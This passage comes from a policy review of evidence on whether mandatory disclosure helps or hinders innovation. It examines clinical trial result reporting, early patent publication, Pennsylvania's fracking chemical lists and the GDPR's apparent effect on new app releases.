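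Other evidence supports the view that failures are informative. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used difference-in-differences to study what companies do with their own projects after a competitor's failure becomes known. News of a failure raised the rate at which companies abandoned projects in the same technology area by 23%, according to a summary in Wang (2024), *Learning from Failure*. Krieger studied responses to news from any source, so the result shows that companies use such information but not how much of it a mandate would add.

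Hsu and colleagues treat the 2007 law as having exposed both successful and failed trials, but until 2017 companies did not have to post results for drugs that were never approved, which included the typical Phase 2 failure. Companies could still have learned from trial designs, voluntary reports and the results of approved drugs that failed against a new disease.

Some of the extra suspensions may instead reflect the Act's new safety requirements. Hsu and colleagues quote speculation in a trade publication that these requirements might make manufacturers hesitate to develop treatments with side effects. They reviewed other legal changes from the period and concluded that none could explain the difference between diseases. Even so, their results are better interpreted as showing the effect of more registration and partial reporting than the effect of publishing failed trials.

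### Slower trials after 2017

The Final Rule is a cleaner test because it made companies publish the failures they had been able to hide. Cunningham and colleagues used commercial databases to follow company-sponsored trials from 2010 to 2019:

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with results public within 24 months | 68% | 78% |
| The same, unsuccessful trials only | 60% | 75% |
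| The same, successful trials only | 85% | 92% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | Nearly 70% | Below 50% |
| Active sites in a Phase 2 cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Under 4 |

The rule clearly changed what companies disclosed. Reporting in the first year after a trial ended stayed much the same, but many results appeared at or just after the new one-year deadline, most of them from unsuccessful trials.

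Development slowed at about the same time. The share of Phase 2 trials that finished within one year fell from 20–25% to 15%. The one-year threshold comes from the label on the paper's graph. The text gives two years, but that must be wrong, because if the median was 700 days, more than half of the earlier trials finished within two years.

An active site is a hospital or clinic that recruits and treats patients for a trial. Opening more sites costs money but produces results sooner, so the number of sites indicates how quickly a company is trying to get results. Cunningham and colleagues had site counts for 1,294 cancer trials. The fall from 8 sites to fewer than 4 was among trials that had been running for two years. When they compared trials of the same age, at all stages, they found a smaller drop, of 1 to 1.5 sites.

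These figures compare trials before and after the rule, and the slowdown appears even in trials that began before it took effect. After adjusting for disease, unfinished Phase 2 trials that began in 2016 reached completion at about 76% of the rate of those that began in 2010, and trials that began in 2017 at 61%. Companies had known about the proposed rule since November 2014, and a two-year trial that started in 2016 would end under the new rule, so they may have been adapting in advance. But the figures would look the same if trials were already slowing for other reasons.

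Among trials without a company sponsor, the share that reported results within two years rose from around 20% to around 60%, a much larger increase than among company trials. One reason may be that the government's medical research agency introduced its own reporting policy for every clinical trial it funds, announced alongside the Final Rule (NIH, 2016). Yet these trials slowed down little, if at all. If the work of preparing reports had caused the delays in company trials, these trials should have slowed as well. Their sponsors have less reason than companies to time research around competitors, so the difference fits the theory of strategic waiting. It also fits any other change that affected only companies, such as a move towards more complicated trials.

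Cunningham and colleagues examined two events that could have distorted the results. The first was the COVID-19 pandemic, which interrupted many trials started in 2018 and 2019 and would make trials begun after the rule look slow. They excluded everything that happened after March 2020, and the slowdown in company trials remained.

The other event was a revision of the international guidelines on good clinical practice, a conduct rule that sets standards for running trials. Regulators adopted it in late 2016, at almost the same time as the Final Rule, and introduced it over the next two years. Cunningham and colleagues consider it an unlikely cause because it mostly updated the standards for new technology and added no major requirements. They also analyzed trials with no European sites, since the European Union applied the revision in June 2017 and the FDA issued its guidance only in March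 2018. This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because American trials that started in 2017 were still running when the FDA issued its guidance.

### Waiting for rivals' results

A more demanding test uses trials that rivals have finished but not yet reported. If companies wait to learn from rivals' results, they should slow down most when many of these results are pending, especially after the Final Rule made publication more likely.

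Drug companies appear to learn from each other's trial results. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies started more Phase 2 trials after other companies reported successes with drugs that have the same mechanism of action, meaning they act on the body in the same way, and fewer after failures. Results for drugs that treat the same kind of disease had the opposite effect, since a rival's success there takes away customers. This effect of competition is less certain, because it disappeared when Cunningham and colleagues allowed for each drug's circumstances in each year. The increase in trials after successes with the same mechanism remained.

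They then grouped cancer drugs by mechanism and, for each drug in each month, counted how many others in its group had completed a Phase 2 trial but not yet reported the results. This evidence is more convincing than the change in the median, because a general rise in costs could not explain a slowdown concentrated in groups with many pending results.

In data covering 64,529 trial-months, the number of pending results made no detectable difference for trials that started before 2017. For later trials, doubling that number reduced the chance of finishing in a given month by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the earlier pattern, compared with an average chance of 1.8%. Doubling was also associated with about 1.1 fewer active or recruiting sites, compared with an average of 13.4.

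Once Cunningham and colleagues accounted for this response, trials begun since 2017 were no longer slower to finish in general. These trials still had about one fewer active site, so pending results do not explain the whole decline in investment.

However, a mechanism with many unreported trials is probably a popular one, where companies also compete for patients and hospitals. If that competition grew after 2017, trials could have slowed down even if no company was waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of trials that companies had started or completed in each group. The effect on the number of sites remained. The effect on completion remained with one of these controls but was no longer statistically significant with the other.

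A company might also have slowed down to protect its own results. The deadline for publication runs from the end of data collection, so a longer trial keeps the results private for longer. Cunningham and colleagues considered whether companies were merely recording later completion dates. That should have shortened the recorded gap between Phase 2 and Phase 3, but the gap did not shorten. However, a company that really did prolong a trial to keep its results secret would be hard to distinguish from one that was waiting to learn. In either case, publication would have caused the delay. California's AI law creates a similar incentive, because a developer can postpone its transparency report by postponing a model's release.

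The test covers cancer trials that were already running. The paper's introduction describes it as evidence that companies delay starting trials, but the regressions measure completion and the number of sites. The drop in follow-on trials after Phase 1 is consistent with delayed starts, but it is also a before-and-after figure.

A recent version of the paper adds a structural model, a set of equations for companies' decisions that researchers can use to simulate untried policies. In the model, a company chooses how many sites to run while it learns from its own patients and from rivals' reports. When many results are pending, a higher chance of disclosure leads the company to open fewer sites, which matches the data.

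So far, Cunningham and colleagues have shown only that their method works on artificial data. They generated trial histories from known values, such as the cost of a site, and checked that the method could recover those values. They have not yet published estimates from real trials, so their work does not yet show how fast companies would have worked without the Final Rule, or whether patients gained more from better-chosen projects than they lost through delay.

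### New trials after failures became public

Wang studied the same rule but found that research increased. She compared diseases for which sponsors had disclosed few results before 2017 with other diseases. Sponsors had published results for about 36% of the completed trials covered by the law in the low-disclosure group, compared with 59% in the other group. The rule could therefore add more new information about the low-disclosure diseases, and by 2022 the gap in disclosure had narrowed from 22 points to 10.

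After the rule took effect, the number of new trials grew 11.9% more for diseases with low disclosure than for other diseases. Excluding COVID-19 research or the pandemic years reduced the estimate to 6–7%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2017, and the difference appeared a year after the rule began, when the first results were due. Phase 1 trials increased first and later phases followed.

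Wang also compared the written summaries of new trials with those of earlier trials by other sponsors. In the affected diseases, new summaries became about 3% more similar to those of past trials that had published results, but not to those of past trials without results. This suggests that researchers were building on what they had read, although similar wording is an indirect sign of learning.

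The increase was entirely in trials of existing drugs, for example in new doses or combinations, so a count of new trials overstates how much new technology the rule produced. Such trials may be all that published failures can encourage within five years, because testing a known drug again is quicker and cheaper than developing a new one.

Wang also found evidence of proprietary costs. Sponsors that already had many trials subject to the rule started fewer trials of the kind it covers than other sponsors did, but no fewer trials in total. They may have moved towards research that the rule exempts, such as Phase 1 trials. Among individual sponsors with enough past trials to compare, Wang found no overall increase in new trials. Increases were concentrated in diseases where a sponsor had little experience and so had more to learn.

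These findings are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, because Wang counted how many trials began, whereas they measured how long companies took to finish them. Companies sponsored only 22.5% of the trials in Wang's data, and most of the rest came from hospitals, universities and similar organisations. A field could therefore have 10% more trials while its commercial trials took 200 days longer. Cunningham and colleagues found that cancer trials slowed most in drug groups with low disclosure rates, which are similar to the fields where Wang found more new trials.

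Published failures may also redirect venture capital. Gu (2025), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Innovation Failure and VC Investment*, studied start-ups' funding after another company disclosed a failed trial. Start-ups using a different technology to treat the same disease became 3.1 percentage points more likely to receive venture capital than firms working on other diseases, a 46% increase relative to the average. Disclosed successes had no such effect.

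A failed trial removes a competitor and also provides information, and either could attract investors to start-ups with other approaches. To separate the two, Gu looked at trials from before the Final Rule that ended without any reported outcome or further activity. Most were presumably failures, but nobody had announced them. Funding for start-ups with other approaches did not rise after these trials ended, which suggests that publication itself made a difference.

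Gu also found that disclosed failures were followed by more trials using mechanisms that nobody had tried against the disease before. This is compatible with Wang's finding that trials of new drugs did not increase, because an existing drug can be tested against a disease for which its mechanism is new. Gu would count that mechanism as novel, but Wang would count the trial as research on an existing drug.

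### When stopping or waiting is a gain

Abandoning a project can be good for society because it avoids duplicated effort. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) argues that a company that keeps quiet about a dead end benefits when competitors pursue it. In medicine, repeating a failure also means that patients volunteer for a treatment that somebody already knows to be ineffective or harmful.

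But a company may stop too soon, because it compares its costs with its own earnings and ignores most of the benefit to patients. Suppose a project would cost $50 million to finish and a success would earn the company $1 billion. If a rival's failure lowers the chance of success from 10% to 4%, expected earnings fall from $100 million to $40 million, and the company stops. If a success would be worth $3 billion to the company and patients together, the project's expected value is still $120 million, which is more than the cost of finishing it, so the company should have continued. If the chance had fallen to 1%, the expected value would have been only $30 million, and stopping would have been right.

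If another company is likely to bring an equally good treatment to market, one more success adds less than $3 billion. Stopping development is most harmful when a disease has few other candidate drugs and the rival's failure is weak evidence about whether the remaining ones will work.

Hsu and colleagues found some signs that companies stopped the right projects. Among listed companies, research spending became more closely related to Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the value of its assets and roughly indicates how promising investors think its opportunities are. This suggests better-targeted investment, but Tobin's Q reflects prospects for profit rather than benefits to patients. Companies with little money suspended projects more readily than others after the law, so some projects may have ended because their owners could not afford to continue them.

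Drugs from projects that began after the 2007 law also had 49% fewer reports of serious adverse events, or about 89 fewer per drug each year. Companies may have dropped dangerous drugs earlier after seeing what happened in other trials. But the number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, which Hsu and colleagues could account for only indirectly, for example through the time since approval. The safety requirements in the same Act may also have caused the drop.

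Waiting has different benefits and drawbacks from stopping, because a company that waits may still complete the project. At Cunningham and colleagues' success rates, between 12 and 22 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 2 reach the market. If each arrives 200 days late, the delays add up to 7 to 12 years of lost patient access across those drugs. Companies do not seem to make up the time later, since the gap before Phase 3 has not shortened.

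By waiting, companies may avoid some of the 78 to 88 failures. If they cancel 20 trials that would have failed, at $20 million each, they save $400 million. That would pay for 20 other Phase 2 trials, which might lead to two to four additional drugs if companies could also fund the later phases. Patients could use each of these drugs for decades, so even a few would be worth more than the years lost to delay.

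The result therefore depends on whether companies spend the savings on other treatments. Hsu and colleagues found that companies started fewer projects after 2007, which suggests that much of the money was not spent on drug development in the same fields. Wang's and Gu's results are more encouraging, but the extra trials Wang found tested existing drugs, and Gu measured funding for start-ups rather than total research.

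Hsu and colleagues made a rough estimate of the consequences for health, using the World Health Organization's measure of years of healthy life lost to death and disability for the 20 leading causes. Between 2000 and 2016, these losses fell by 8.27% for diseases where growth in drug projects held up better after the law, and rose by 4.21% for the others. If losses in the second group had also fallen by 8.27%, people would have gained 7.6 million years of healthy life.

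They then divided the diseases by trends in serious adverse events. The burden fell by 8.76%, or 10.2 million years, in the diseases where those trends had improved most. Both calculations divide the same diseases and may count some of the same improvement, so the 2.6 million-year difference between them cannot be taken as the number of years the law saved.

Neither figure isolates the law's effect. Seven of the 16 years came before the law, and a project that a company abandoned in 2008 would have had little time to reach patients by 2016. Public health programmes and older medicines also changed the burden of these diseases. Hsu and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare to future research.

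## Do followers gain more than leaders lose when technical details are published?

Competitors can learn from trial results whether a drug works, but a patent application or a list of fracking chemicals can also help them reproduce a technology. Two sets of American rules made firms publish such technical details, and other firms appear to have learned from both. The evidence on the firms that developed the technology is less consistent. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether earlier patent publication raised or lowered research spending, and Pennsylvania's gas companies tried fewer new chemical mixtures once competitors could read their formulas.

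### Earlier publication of patents

Congress passed the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 partly because it thought secrecy led American researchers to duplicate their foreign competitors' work. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) found that the Act brought patent publication forward by about a year and a half on average. The more detailed figures below come from Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu's 2022 working paper.

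Inventors kept some protection. An applicant who did not seek a patent abroad could opt out of early publication, and 8.6% of successful applicants did so between 2000 and 2003. The Act also let patent holders seek royalties from anyone who had used the invention between publication and grant, if the published claims were substantially the same as the final ones. Applicants who were refused a patent got no royalties, although competitors could still read their published applications.

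The Act therefore both required publication and created a new legal right. It also made smaller changes to patent law, such as extending patents to compensate inventors for delays at the patent office. Hegde and colleagues consider these changes too minor to explain their results.

### American patents and their European twins

Inventors often seek patents on the same invention in the United States and Europe. Since 1977, the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months, so the Act changed the publication date of only the American application. Hegde and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 316,563 American patents filed from 1998 to 2003 with their European counterparts. Because each pair covers the same invention, differences in quality between inventions cannot explain the results.

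After the Act, later patents cited the American patents 14.7% more over ten years, relative to their twins, but less over the first three years. The early drop is perhaps because citations are counted from publication. Before the Act, an American patent was published on the day it was granted, when patents tend to attract attention.

American patents also received their first citations 25% to 29% sooner after filing. Some of that speedup is automatic, because nobody can cite an application that is still secret. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning because patent examiners add some of them.

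American publication mattered even though the European twin had already revealed the invention. Hegde and colleagues argue that this is because inventors mainly search their own country's patents. When they repeated the comparison with Japanese twins, which few Americans can read, the wait for a first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% in the equivalent European test. Citations to the European twins did not fall, so inventors had not simply switched from citing one document to the other.

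The evidence on duplicated effort is weaker. Hegde and colleagues used the technical categories that patent offices assign to measure how much each patent overlapped with other organisations' later patents in the same field. Overlap rose by 12% for a typical pair of patents but fell by 2.1% for very similar pairs, those at the 95th percentile of overlap. This is consistent with inventors borrowing more from distant work and repeating less of the work closest to their own. But the fall is small, and it did not appear when the researchers compared the patents' wording instead of their categories.

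### Research spending

Comparing twins cannot show whether companies did more research, because both patents come from the same research. Hegde and colleagues therefore compared listed companies by how slowly the patent office had granted patents in their fields. The slower the grants had been, the more the Act accelerated publication. Companies in fields where the Act brought publication forward by about 16 months more than in other fields increased their research spending by about 4%.

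Another provision of the Act, which lengthened patents to make up for delays, could have contributed to this increase. The extra time was worth most to companies in slow fields, the same companies that the study treats as most exposed to early publication.

Valentine's (2019) dissertation on the same law, *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, reached the opposite conclusion. She found that affected firms cut research spending relative to their size by 10% to 13%. The cuts came from smaller firms, which also lost market share, as the Nobel laureates had feared. The largest quarter of firms made no such cut. The result held after she excluded high-tech firms, which the collapse of the internet bubble in 2000 may have hit hardest.

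The two studies may disagree because they define an affected company differently. Valentine used the average time before a firm's own inventions were published anywhere in the world. A firm that already published quickly in Europe had little left to reveal, so she counted it as unaffected. Hegde and colleagues would count the same firm as heavily exposed if American patents in its field were slow to appear. Such a firm could now read its competitors' applications sooner while revealing little more of its own work. Their estimate therefore probably captures more of the gain from reading competitors' applications, while hers captures more of the loss from disclosing inventions to competitors.

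In *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, Kim and Valentine (2021) found that innovation rose at firms whose rivals revealed more and fell at firms that revealed more themselves. Their main measure compares how long a firm's patent applications used to stay secret with how long its rivals' did. Suppose firm A's applications had stayed secret for 24 months and its rivals' for 48. Under the 18-month rule, firm A publishes 6 months sooner but can read its rivals' work 30 months sooner. If firm B's figures are the reverse, it publishes 30 months sooner and can read its rivals' work 6 months sooner.

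These results support both the spillover and proprietary cost theories. However, a measure based on the ratio of a firm's secrecy to its rivals' can identify winners and losers without showing whether their industry innovated more in total. Firms with long delays may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they spent on patent lawyers.

*Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation* (Kim, 2019) found that firms with a lot to lose from informing competitors responded by changing the text of their patents to obscure commercially useful information. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) compared patents handled by strict and lenient examiners, whom the patent office assigns more or less by chance. Lenient examiners approved less informative patents, which led to less follow-on innovation.

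### Copying fracking recipes

Pennsylvania introduced its fracking rule in two steps, so researchers can separate the effects of publication from those of reporting to the regulator. From February 2011, companies had to tell the state regulator which chemicals they used in each well and at what concentration. Competitors could see these reports, but they had to book an appointment weeks ahead and could read only about 25 documents a day. Electronic copies were often 18 months late. From April 2012, companies had to post the lists on FracFocus, a public website.

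Competitors could already see how much gas each well produced, so they could now compare each well's recipe with its output. The companies had already been compiling the lists for the regulator, so any change after April 2012 is more likely to be due to publishing the lists than to compiling them.

For *Learning by Viewing?* (2018), Fetter, Steck and colleagues obtained the earlier reports through public records requests and other methods. They combined these with the FracFocus data to get the recipes for 4,862 wells and the dates when competitors could first see them. They scored the similarity of every pair of recipes from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (identical).

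Recipes from two different companies scored about 0.2 lower on similarity than recipes from the same company. If the earlier recipe was public when the second company fractured its well, the gap narrowed by only about 0.01. Even the direction of this effect is uncertain, because in a separate analysis of wells with known contractors, recipes were slightly less similar when the earlier one was public. Sharing a contractor raised similarity by about 0.1, so companies were probably learning more about each other's average practice from contractors than from the website.

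Gas output provides better evidence of useful copying. Fetter and colleagues calculated how closely each well's recipe resembled those of productive companies, with separate scores for public and hidden recipes. For an otherwise average well drilled by the operator Hunt in the state's northeast, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity to public recipes raised predicted output by 29%. Similarity to hidden recipes made no detectable difference, though it should have helped too if the whole industry had merely been converging on better mixtures.

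The estimated effect shrinks by about two-fifths when the researchers account more precisely for the amount of gas underground, but remains statistically significant. Companies that began to study competitors' recipes may have improved their drilling in other ways at the same time.

A later version of the paper, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), found that copying helped only when the public recipe came from the same region of Pennsylvania. Shale in the northeast is harder than in the southwest, so a mixture that works in one place may not suit the other. Competitors needed to know both what was in a recipe and where a company had used it, and the public listing included both.

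### Fewer experiments

To find out whether companies tried fewer new mixtures, Fetter and colleagues grouped similar recipes among the 1,000 most recent wells and classed a new well as an experiment if it fitted none of the groups. Experiments fell from 6.6% of wells before April 2012 to 3.8% afterwards. A breakdown by how productive the companies were gives the following figures:

| Companies | Experiments before, as share of wells | Experiments after, as share of wells | Copying by other companies |
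|---|---|---|---|
| Least productive quarter | 7.4% | 1.0% | None before or after |
| Second quarter | 4.9% | 1.5% | Increased |
| Third quarter | 2.0% | 3.0% | Increased |
| Most productive quarter | 10.3% | 3.5% | Increased most |

All four later figures are below the overall rate of 3.8%, a mismatch the paper does not explain. Both sets of figures still show a decline.

The companies that others copied most cut back sharply on experiments, and Fetter and colleagues conclude from this that publication weakened the incentive to experiment. But the least productive companies cut back by almost as many percentage points, and fear of imitation cannot explain their decline because nobody copied their experiments. They may have found it cheaper to use a better company's recipe than to keep testing their own, in which case cutting back was a sensible saving rather than a loss.

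It is also unclear how much the leaders stood to lose. Gas companies sell the same commodity at a market price, so they lose few customers when a competitor drills a better well. The leaders could still lose an advantage in bidding for drilling rights.

The decline among the leaders is a fragile result. The figures from before publication cover seven months, in which the most productive companies ran only 11 experiments. Every company in the state had to start publishing on the same date, so there was no exempt group for comparison, and experimentation may have been falling anyway as the technology matured.

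Public scrutiny is another possible cause. Companies may have avoided unfamiliar chemicals because residents could now read about them, and shifted their research towards safer mixtures. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2024) found that disclosure laws reduced fracking-related contaminants in surface water by 9% to 14%, without a significant fall in fracking activity. The laws therefore seem to have affected companies' fracking methods more than the number of wells they fractured.

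### The role of exclusive rights

A patent holder can stop others from using an invention even after they have read about it. When the invention is published early, the holder mainly loses its lead on the next invention and some secrecy about its plans. Gas companies had no such right over their mixtures. Fetter and colleagues report that the companies did not patent them, probably because a competitor could get around a patent by changing the mixture slightly. They also cite a survey in which research managers in the petroleum industry considered secrecy effective for 57% of their process innovations and patents for 37%.

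Suppose an invention costs $3 million to develop and gives its owner an advantage worth $1 million a year for ten years. If a patent protects it, early publication might cost the owner $1 million by helping rivals with the next invention, but the project still earns $6 million after costs. Without a patent, if rivals copy the invention two years after publication, the owner earns $2 million before costs and loses $1 million overall. Competitors would gain more from each unpatented invention, but firms would have less reason to develop them.

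Other evidence shows how much readers can gain when inventors keep their rights. The US patent office opened regional patent libraries between 1975 and 1997, before most people could search patents online. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger found in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* that local patenting rose by 17% after a library opened, relative to regions with other federal libraries. The patents were already public and carried the same rights in every region, so the libraries made the knowledge easier to find without reducing their owners' rights.

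The contrast between patents and fracking fits the theory that exclusive rights protect the incentive to innovate, but does not prove it, because the two rules differed in other ways. The patent law mostly made successful applicants publish earlier what they had already agreed to disclose in return for a patent, whereas the fracking rule exposed recipes that companies might have kept secret indefinitely. Inventors could also avoid early publication by opting out or by not applying for a patent. Boot and Vladimirov (2024) analyse how disclosure can lead firms to patent less and rely more on trade secrecy. Gas companies could withhold individual ingredients as trade secrets, but they could not avoid the rule altogether and still fracture wells in Pennsylvania.

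Kim and Valentine found that some firms innovated less after revealing more, even with exclusive rights. A firm that must publish equally useful information without any legal protection should expect to lose at least as much. The loss depends on whether competitors can use what they read. Pennsylvania's fracking recipes were valuable because they came with quantities, locations and results. Leaving out such details would protect the developer but also reduce what others could learn. Fracking disclosure would be a closer precedent than patents for a law that made AI developers publish trade secrets such as training methods.

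## Did the GDPR keep small firms out, and was disclosure the cause?

The GDPR probably discouraged many small developers from releasing apps, but its disclosure duties were probably a minor cause. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the number of new apps on Google's store fell by 47% after the law took effect, the figure that ITIF cites. That estimate covers the whole law, including its conduct rules. The study also had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

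### Disclosure and conduct in one law

| Duty under the GDPR | Type | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a privacy notice explaining what data the organisation collects and why | Disclosure | Users, and anyone else who reads it |
| Report a serious data breach | Disclosure | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| Keep records of how the organisation uses personal data | Documentation | The regulator, if it asks |
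| Have consent or another legal basis for using data | Conduct | – |
| Collect no more data than necessary, and use it only for the stated purpose | Conduct | – |
| Correct, delete or hand over a person's data on request | Conduct | – |
| Appoint a data protection officer, in some organisations | Conduct | – |

A privacy notice might reveal that an app collects location data, but not how the app works, so it rarely helps a competitor build anything. Proprietary costs should therefore be small, and the disclosure duties should slow development mainly through the fixed cost of preparing documents.

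The conduct rules can reduce an app's income as well as raise its costs. Developers had to ask customers for permission before using their data to target advertisements, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* explains. Advertising brought in just over two-thirds of all app revenue from 2016 to 2019.

Requiring consent also makes an honest notice more harmful to the developer, because a user who reads that an app sells location data may refuse permission.

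### Fewer apps after May 2018

Janßen and colleagues collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about a third by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. The apps that left around that time made up a third of the market but about 3.3% of usage.

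Entry was harder to measure because Janßen and colleagues found new apps through Google's suggestions of "similar" apps, and they saw only 44% of apps in the quarter of their release. A simple count would therefore show a steep drop in the final quarter even if developers had released as many apps as before. To avoid this, they compared groups of apps after the same waiting time, for example by counting only apps found within two quarters of release.

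| Outcome | Apps released after the GDPR compared with earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Number of new apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Usage of each quarter's new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |
| Share of new apps requesting privacy-sensitive permissions | −6.5 percentage points |

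The standard error for the first figure implies a 95% confidence interval for the fall of about 30% to 60%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the estimate depends on only a few quarters of new apps after the law.

These figures count apps, not firms. Janßen and colleagues surveyed about 650 German app developers in October 2019 and found that 39% developed apps as a hobby and only 43% earned any revenue from them. A fall in new apps could therefore mean that hobbyists stopped publishing, that companies each released fewer apps, or that would-be founders never started. The study does not distinguish between these explanations, so it is only indirect evidence that the law kept small firms out.

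### Google's own clean-up

The Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) argued in *Response* that Google, rather than the GDPR, was responsible for much of the fall in the number of apps. They pointed out that the decline came in several episodes, some of them before the law applied. Google's app store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April. The number then stayed level for almost a month. A further decline of about 750,000 began on 19 May, six days before the law took effect, and lasted until October.

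Google had begun removing apps that were outdated or broke its privacy rules, and it was getting better at detecting clones of popular apps. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and the number of apps in its store barely changed in mid-2018. If the GDPR had made a third of apps unprofitable, Apple's store should have shrunk too.

The places where apps disappeared also fit this explanation. Within a year, 42% of apps from EU-based developers had left, compared with between 38% and 50% in each of six other countries, including India and Japan. The GDPR applies to foreign developers with users in the EU, so they too had reason to withdraw their apps from Europe, but Janßen and colleagues found that the missing apps had also left Google's stores outside the EU. Europe accounted for less than 18% of the store's revenue, so it seems unlikely that a European law led so many developers to withdraw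 their apps worldwide.

Janßen and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism. They noted that Google announced a privacy crackdown in early 2017 and a stricter review process in late 2019, the first too early and the second too late to explain a spike in mid-2018. Kollnig and Binns answered that Google carried out much of the first crackdown only in 2018. They inferred this because the number of apps did not fall noticeably in 2017, but they had no record of which apps Google had removed.

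The characteristics of the missing apps don't settle the question either. Among apps that requested at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of apps that requested none. Apps that left had also received fewer updates. Both patterns could result from developers avoiding the cost of complying with the GDPR, but also from a clean-up of outdated and intrusive apps. Developers of apps without sensitive permissions had less reason to worry about a privacy law, yet those apps still left at about four times the normal rate.

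The evidence on new apps is stronger. By late 2018, entry had halved on both Apple's and Google's stores, and a clean-up by Google cannot explain the fall on Apple's. An independent count by the analytics company AppBrain also showed entry on Google's store falling from about 200,000 apps a quarter to about 100,000. The independent count is useful because Google changed its store's recommendations in 2018, which could have hidden new apps from researchers who relied on them.

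The timing is less convincing. Entry on both stores began to fall after the middle of 2017, before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues expected some early decline, because an app earns money for years after its release and developers could see the law coming. But when they searched online forums, they found that app developers hardly discussed the GDPR until early 2018. Some of the early decline therefore probably had another cause, such as a crowded market. If that cause persisted, the 47% figure overstates the effect of the law.

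Google also announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support a recent version of Android. Kollnig and Binns thought this led to the removal of old apps, but an article they cite says the requirement applied to new and updated apps. The requirement may instead have made apps more work to release from late 2018, which would have reduced entry on Google's store but not on Apple's.

### How lost apps become lost value

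A fall in the number of new apps would do little harm if the missing ones would have failed anyway. The harm depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. Suppose developers plan 100 apps, 10 of which would become popular, and a new law leads them to cancel half. If they can predict success perfectly, they cancel 50 of the failures and users still get all 10 popular apps. If they can't predict it at all, they cancel about 5 of the popular ones.

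Janßen and colleagues found something closer to the second case. The number of new apps fell by 47%, and usage of each quarter's new apps fell by 45%. If developers had cancelled only their weakest ideas, usage would have fallen much less.

Janßen and colleagues then estimated the lost consumer surplus, which is the benefit users get from apps beyond what they pay. Losing half of all apps does not halve this benefit, because users can often switch to something similar. In their model, a number called σ measures how easily one app replaces another. It is 0 if apps are no closer substitutes for one another than for not getting a new app, and 1 if they are interchangeable. If a fraction *n* of apps remains, chosen at random, and most people would not have got a new app in a given quarter anyway, the remaining surplus is approximately:

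n^(1 − σ)

The estimate of σ was 0.36. With 52.8% of apps remaining, users keep 0.528^(1 − 0.36), or about 0.66, of the benefit, so they lose about a third. The full model gives a loss of 32%.

The loss of a third of the value users get from apps is a simulated result, not one observed in 2018 or 2019. The simulation describes the long run, after every app from before the law has left the market and smaller groups of new apps have replaced them.

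The result is also sensitive to the assumption that developers cannot predict success at all. The number of apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, somewhat less than the total, which suggests that developers could predict success slightly. Janßen and colleagues found that a correlation of only 0.12 between predicted and actual quality would explain the difference. That correlation reduces the estimated loss of consumer surplus from 32% to 17.5%. If apps were much easier to replace (σ = 0.75) but success were still unpredictable, the loss would be about 13%.

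Janßen and colleagues' main estimate of the loss is $28.74 per user a year. They compared this with a privacy gain of between $1.13 and $11.25 per user, based on other researchers' estimates of what people would pay to avoid intrusive permissions. The comparison is weak because they say elsewhere that they do not rely heavily on their dollar figures, and because it measures privacy only by the permissions that apps request, which leaves out the value of being able to delete data or learn about a breach.

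Too many apps may even have been entering the market before the GDPR. Each new app costs money to develop, and some of its users would otherwise have used a similar app. On the model's assumptions, entry was too high if the true benefit to users was less than 28% of the dollar estimate. Somewhat fewer new apps would then have saved more in development costs than users lost.

### Venture capital and web technology

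*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared technology start-ups in the EU with those in the United States, and found that investment in the European start-ups fell relative to the American ones after the law took effect. The app study could not use this method, called difference-in-differences, because it had no unaffected group to compare against. The American start-ups are an imperfect comparison group, however. Those with European customers also had to comply, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Investors may also have moved money from Europe to America, which would make it look larger.

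Investors care about both a start-up's compliance costs and the revenue it can earn from data. A decline in investment, like a decline in new apps, therefore cannot show which part of the law was responsible.

Small firms can also lose market share to larger ones. Websites commonly use outside companies to place advertisements or analyse their visitors. Janßen and colleagues cite Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), who found that websites used fewer of these companies after the GDPR and that the market became more concentrated. A website owner may find it easier to trust one large supplier with visitors' data than to check several small ones. Concern about how suppliers handle data is mainly a response to conduct rules, though a website with fewer suppliers also has less to explain in its privacy notice.

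The reduction in the number of suppliers was temporary, but app entry did not recover soon. AppBrain counted about 60,000 new apps a quarter on Google's store in 2020, less than a third of the level before the law. By then the pandemic and two more years of changes in the app market could also have affected entry, so the low figure is not evidence that the GDPR was still causing the decline.

### How much to credit to disclosure

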